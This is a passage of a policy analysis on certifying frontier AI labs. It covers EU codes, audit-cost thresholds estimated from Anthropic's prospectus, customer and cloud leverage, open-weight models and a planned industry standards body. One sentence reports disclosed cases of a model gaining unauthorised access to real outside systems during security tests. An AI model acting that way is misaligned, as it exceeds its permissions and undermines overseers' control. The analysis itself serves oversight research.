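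The six holders all sell AI to large organisations. Of the labs without certificates, Meta depends on advertising, and DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models that anyone can download. This is roughly what we would expect if labs got certified because business customers wanted it. But certification is cheap for companies this large, so they may have only wanted to answer fewer customer questionnaires, or to avoid being the only lab without a certificate.

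European law could also shift demand to a different standard. CEPA reports that in July 2026 the European standards bodies published the first standard for complying with the EU's AI Act, which covers quality controls at companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Once the Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the law, a benefit ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't offer. Bologa expects companies to adopt both. The large labs can afford that, but a small supplier might keep only the European standard because of its legal value.

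### What has it cost to refuse the EU's code?

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The code describes one way to meet these requirements, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs it makes a promise to the Commission but doesn't receive a certificate.

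Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Companies face no penalty just for refusing to sign the code. The Commission said that companies that don't sign would have to show compliance in some other way and might receive more requests for information. Since August 2026 it has also had the power to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these fines are for breaking the Act, and companies that signed the code can be fined too.

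There is no sign that Meta has paid a fine or lost significant sales because it refused to sign the code. For a company of Meta's size, answering extra questions is a small burden. Most of the leading Western labs signed anyway, probably because they had to obey the law behind the code either way.

### Has any lab had a whole-company audit?

No leading lab appears to have had an audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose. Outsiders do test individual models, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that labs grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, and one release at a time. Evaluators on those terms can't examine what the lab chooses not to show them.

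Anthropic may go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab. On this reading, Anthropic would take other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did. Embedded evaluators could see much more than someone testing a finished model, but to certify the lab they would need a written standard to check it against and the freedom to report a failure.

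### How much could customers cost Anthropic?

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public, shows in unusual detail where a lab's money comes from. It doesn't divide revenue between businesses, consumers and governments, but other figures give a good idea of the split. Those in the table come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's summary of the prospectus; Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026); and an earlier estimate by PitchBook (2026).

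| Source of revenue | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Customers paying at least $100,000 a year | 74%, year to September 2026 | Company figure |
| Five largest customers | About 25%, first nine months of 2026 | Company figure |
| Sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces | Nearly half | Company figure |
| Charges based on usage | 79%, first nine months of 2026 | Company figure |
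| Subscriptions | 21%, first nine months of 2026 | Company figure |
| All business customers | 80% | PitchBook's estimate, June 2026 |
| Governments | No separate figure | – |

Few individuals spend $100,000 a year on a chatbot, so organisations must provide at least about 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Some of its roughly 40 million smaller customers are also businesses, so PitchBook's figure of 80% is plausible.

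We can use these figures to make a rough estimate of Anthropic's joining threshold. The large customers paid $26.1 billion over the year. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out costs such as employees' shares, was 15% in the third quarter. At that margin, these customers bring in about $3.9 billion of profit a year. If a thorough whole-company audit costs $5 million a year, the threshold is:

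$5 million / $3.9 billion ≈ 0.13%

Anthropic would therefore recover the auditor's fee if the audit kept customers who spend $33 million a year. Losing customers could cost the company more than its margin on their spending, because it has promised to pay for computing power whether or not anyone uses it. Sacra puts the payments due in the year from September 2026 at $69.8 billion.

The fee is not what keeps a lab like this from being audited, but meeting a strict standard could cost far more. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. If a certificate required the lab to keep all such customers out from the start, it would lose roughly $265–370 million of profit a year at the same 15% margin. Together with the $5 million fee, that loss would raise the threshold to between 7% and 10%.

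That figure is probably too high for this one requirement, since Anthropic already removes some of these customers when it finds them. A standard could also delay a new model or produce records that plaintiffs later use in court, and either might cost more than losing the customers. Still, large buyers could withhold well over 10% if they wanted to.

### Who has enough business to make a lab listen?

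A typical customer has little power over a frontier lab, but Anthropic's five largest customers together paid it about $8.3 billion in nine months, an average of $1.7 billion each. If one of them made an outside audit a condition of its next contract, Anthropic would have an obvious reason to agree.

Customers can also switch providers more easily than a bank that has built everything around one model. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. It cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. This shows that some customers can leave, but not that they would leave over safety, since Spellbook had a commercial reason.

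The cloud marketplaces might have the most influence. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft each handled a third of Anthropic's marketplace sales, any one of them could put about 16% of Anthropic's revenue at risk by refusing to list models from labs without an audit. In practice, some buyers would go to another marketplace or buy directly from Anthropic.

All three compete with Anthropic for users, so none is a neutral gatekeeper. Google is also one of Anthropic's investors and largest suppliers of computing power. A rule against unaudited models might keep a dangerous product off the market, or it might only block a rival's product. If all three agreed on the rule, they could face a competition lawsuit like the one over gas burners.

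### Labs and models beyond customers' reach

Business customers matter less to a lab that serves mostly individuals. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 27.4% for Google's Gemini and 5.4% for Claude. These are shares of users, not revenue, and OpenAI also sells a great deal to businesses. But a lab with as many individual users as OpenAI can rely more on them if banks refuse to buy from it.

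If certification cost such a lab more than all its profit from businesses, its joining threshold would be above 100%. It would then join only if individual subscribers started to care about certification, or if somebody else paid for it.

A lab that sells nothing has no threshold, because it has no sales to lose. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. Only investors, or suppliers such as cloud companies, could press a lab like that to get certified.

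Investors don't always have the votes to require an audit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect the majority of the board. Outside shareholders can ask for an audit, as Home Depot's shareholders asked for certified wood, but they can't force one if the founders and the trust oppose it.

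Customers also see little of what a lab does with its own models. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A bank that buys Claude never sees the models doing this work and has no use for a certificate covering them. Yet some of the most worrying incidents happen before a sale. Nolan says Anthropic disclosed cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

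Certification schemes may find it hardest to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek offer them as cheaper alternatives that customers can adapt. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, which Sacra sees as a sign that these labs now compete on reasoning and agents as well as with smaller, cheaper models.

This limits how strict certification can be. Suppose a closed model is three months ahead of the best open-weight one. If certification delayed its release by three months, the lab would lose its lead over an uncertified model that customers can download. Buyers who care mostly about performance and price would have little reason to wait for the certified model.

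Open-weight models can also reach customers inside products from certified companies. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has an AIUC-1 certificate for an AI agent. According to Sacra, Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American companies such as Fireworks also run Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data. This addresses buyers' privacy concerns, but nobody in the supply chain has to check how Moonshot trained the model.

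Developers can get open-weight models certified. IBM gives away the weights of its Granite models and got them certified, presumably because it sells related services to large companies. However, if an auditor later finds a serious fault, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### From voluntary reviews to compulsory ones

In the summer of 2026 the American government showed that it needed no new law to stop a lab from selling a model. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework, under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let the company release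 them again until 1 July.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes Anthropic negotiating for two and a half weeks with no established rules to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model more widely after testing and negotiations with the Commerce Department. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

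Officials meanwhile tried to formalize the arrangement. At the start of July, they were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models with AI companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan on 14 July. He wants an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI industry would provide most of the body's funding, and most of its board members would be independent.

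Under the plan, labs would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a lab would have to pass them before releasing any frontier model in the United States, whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin. Hassabis also expects labs to want the label, because being tested would mark a model as important.

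Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. Nguyen and colleagues say Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal.

The government's involvement then stalled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, officials drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved.

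OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By late September, the three companies planned to start their own body without government oversight, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

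The new body's planned work includes rules for reporting safety incidents, support for outside testing before release, and a system for approving independent auditors. The approval system could be the most useful of these for certification, since someone has to decide who is qualified to audit a whole company. The founders had not decided whether the body would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members of the working group thought had too few resources.

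### Will this supply the missing critical mass?

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all met the same demanding standard, business customers could insist on it without giving up much choice. A bank that could pick any of the three would have little need for a lab that didn't meet the standard.

However, the plan so far commits only labs, and no group of banks, insurers or cloud companies has promised to refuse models that lack the new body's approval. 李 says Meta and many developers of open-weight models aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Those are also the developers that business customers have the least power over.

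FINRA is a poor example of a voluntary scheme because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. The labs' version had no defined enforcement powers in September. If it expelled a lab, the lab could keep selling unless customers stopped buying or the government intervened.

Competitors also doubt that the three labs would write fair rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable, because a requirement that costs $20 million a year is trivial for Anthropic but could keep a small developer out of the market.

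Nguyen and colleagues suggest that funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards, labs pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. They would also tie the labs' funding to guaranteed access, including to models used only inside the company, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would deal with more of the problem than an independent board would, and it would cover internal uses that customers can't see.

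They would also rather certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring than a single test of one model, which soon goes out of date. Continuous monitoring would be a real improvement. Certifying processes is riskier, because Responsible Care required many practices of chemical companies without requiring any results. Unless the new standard limits how much risk a lab may accept, it could repeat the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001 at much greater expense.

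Fear of the government may do more to persuade labs to get certified than any customer has. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If the two withdrawn models brought in a fifth of that, losing them for 19 days would have cost roughly $480 million in revenue, though some customers would have used older models instead. A $5 million audit would then be worth buying if it reduced the chance of another such government order by about one percentage point.

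But a lab can count on that benefit only if officials say in advance what an audit will spare it, and in June they had no such rule. A government promise of faster release for labs with an approved audit would give labs a strong reason to join without requiring them to. If officials kept deciding case by case, a lab might gain more by spending the money on lobbying.

A compulsory government review would replace the voluntary route for the models it covered. Customers would no longer have to refuse untested frontier models, because nobody could lawfully release them in the United States. Some might then stop asking for private certificates, assuming the government had already checked. But a private certificate could still be useful for questions the review didn't cover. For example, if the review tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, a bank might still want a certificate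 showing how often the model misstates a repayment date.

State audit duties like those taken up in Illinois and New York could reduce the extra cost of certification, as hygiene rules do for poultry plants, but only if the auditor can use the same evidence for the state audit and certification. If states set different rules, a lab could end up paying for several audits and be unwilling to volunteer for another. Congress could set a single national rule, but the Great American AI Act is still a draft.

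Even a compulsory review before release would leave gaps. A lab could use a model internally for months before submitting it, unless the rules also covered internal use. A foreign developer with no American business to lose could publish a model's weights online, and people in the United States could download them. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, which would keep it from most large businesses but not from people who can run it on their own computers.
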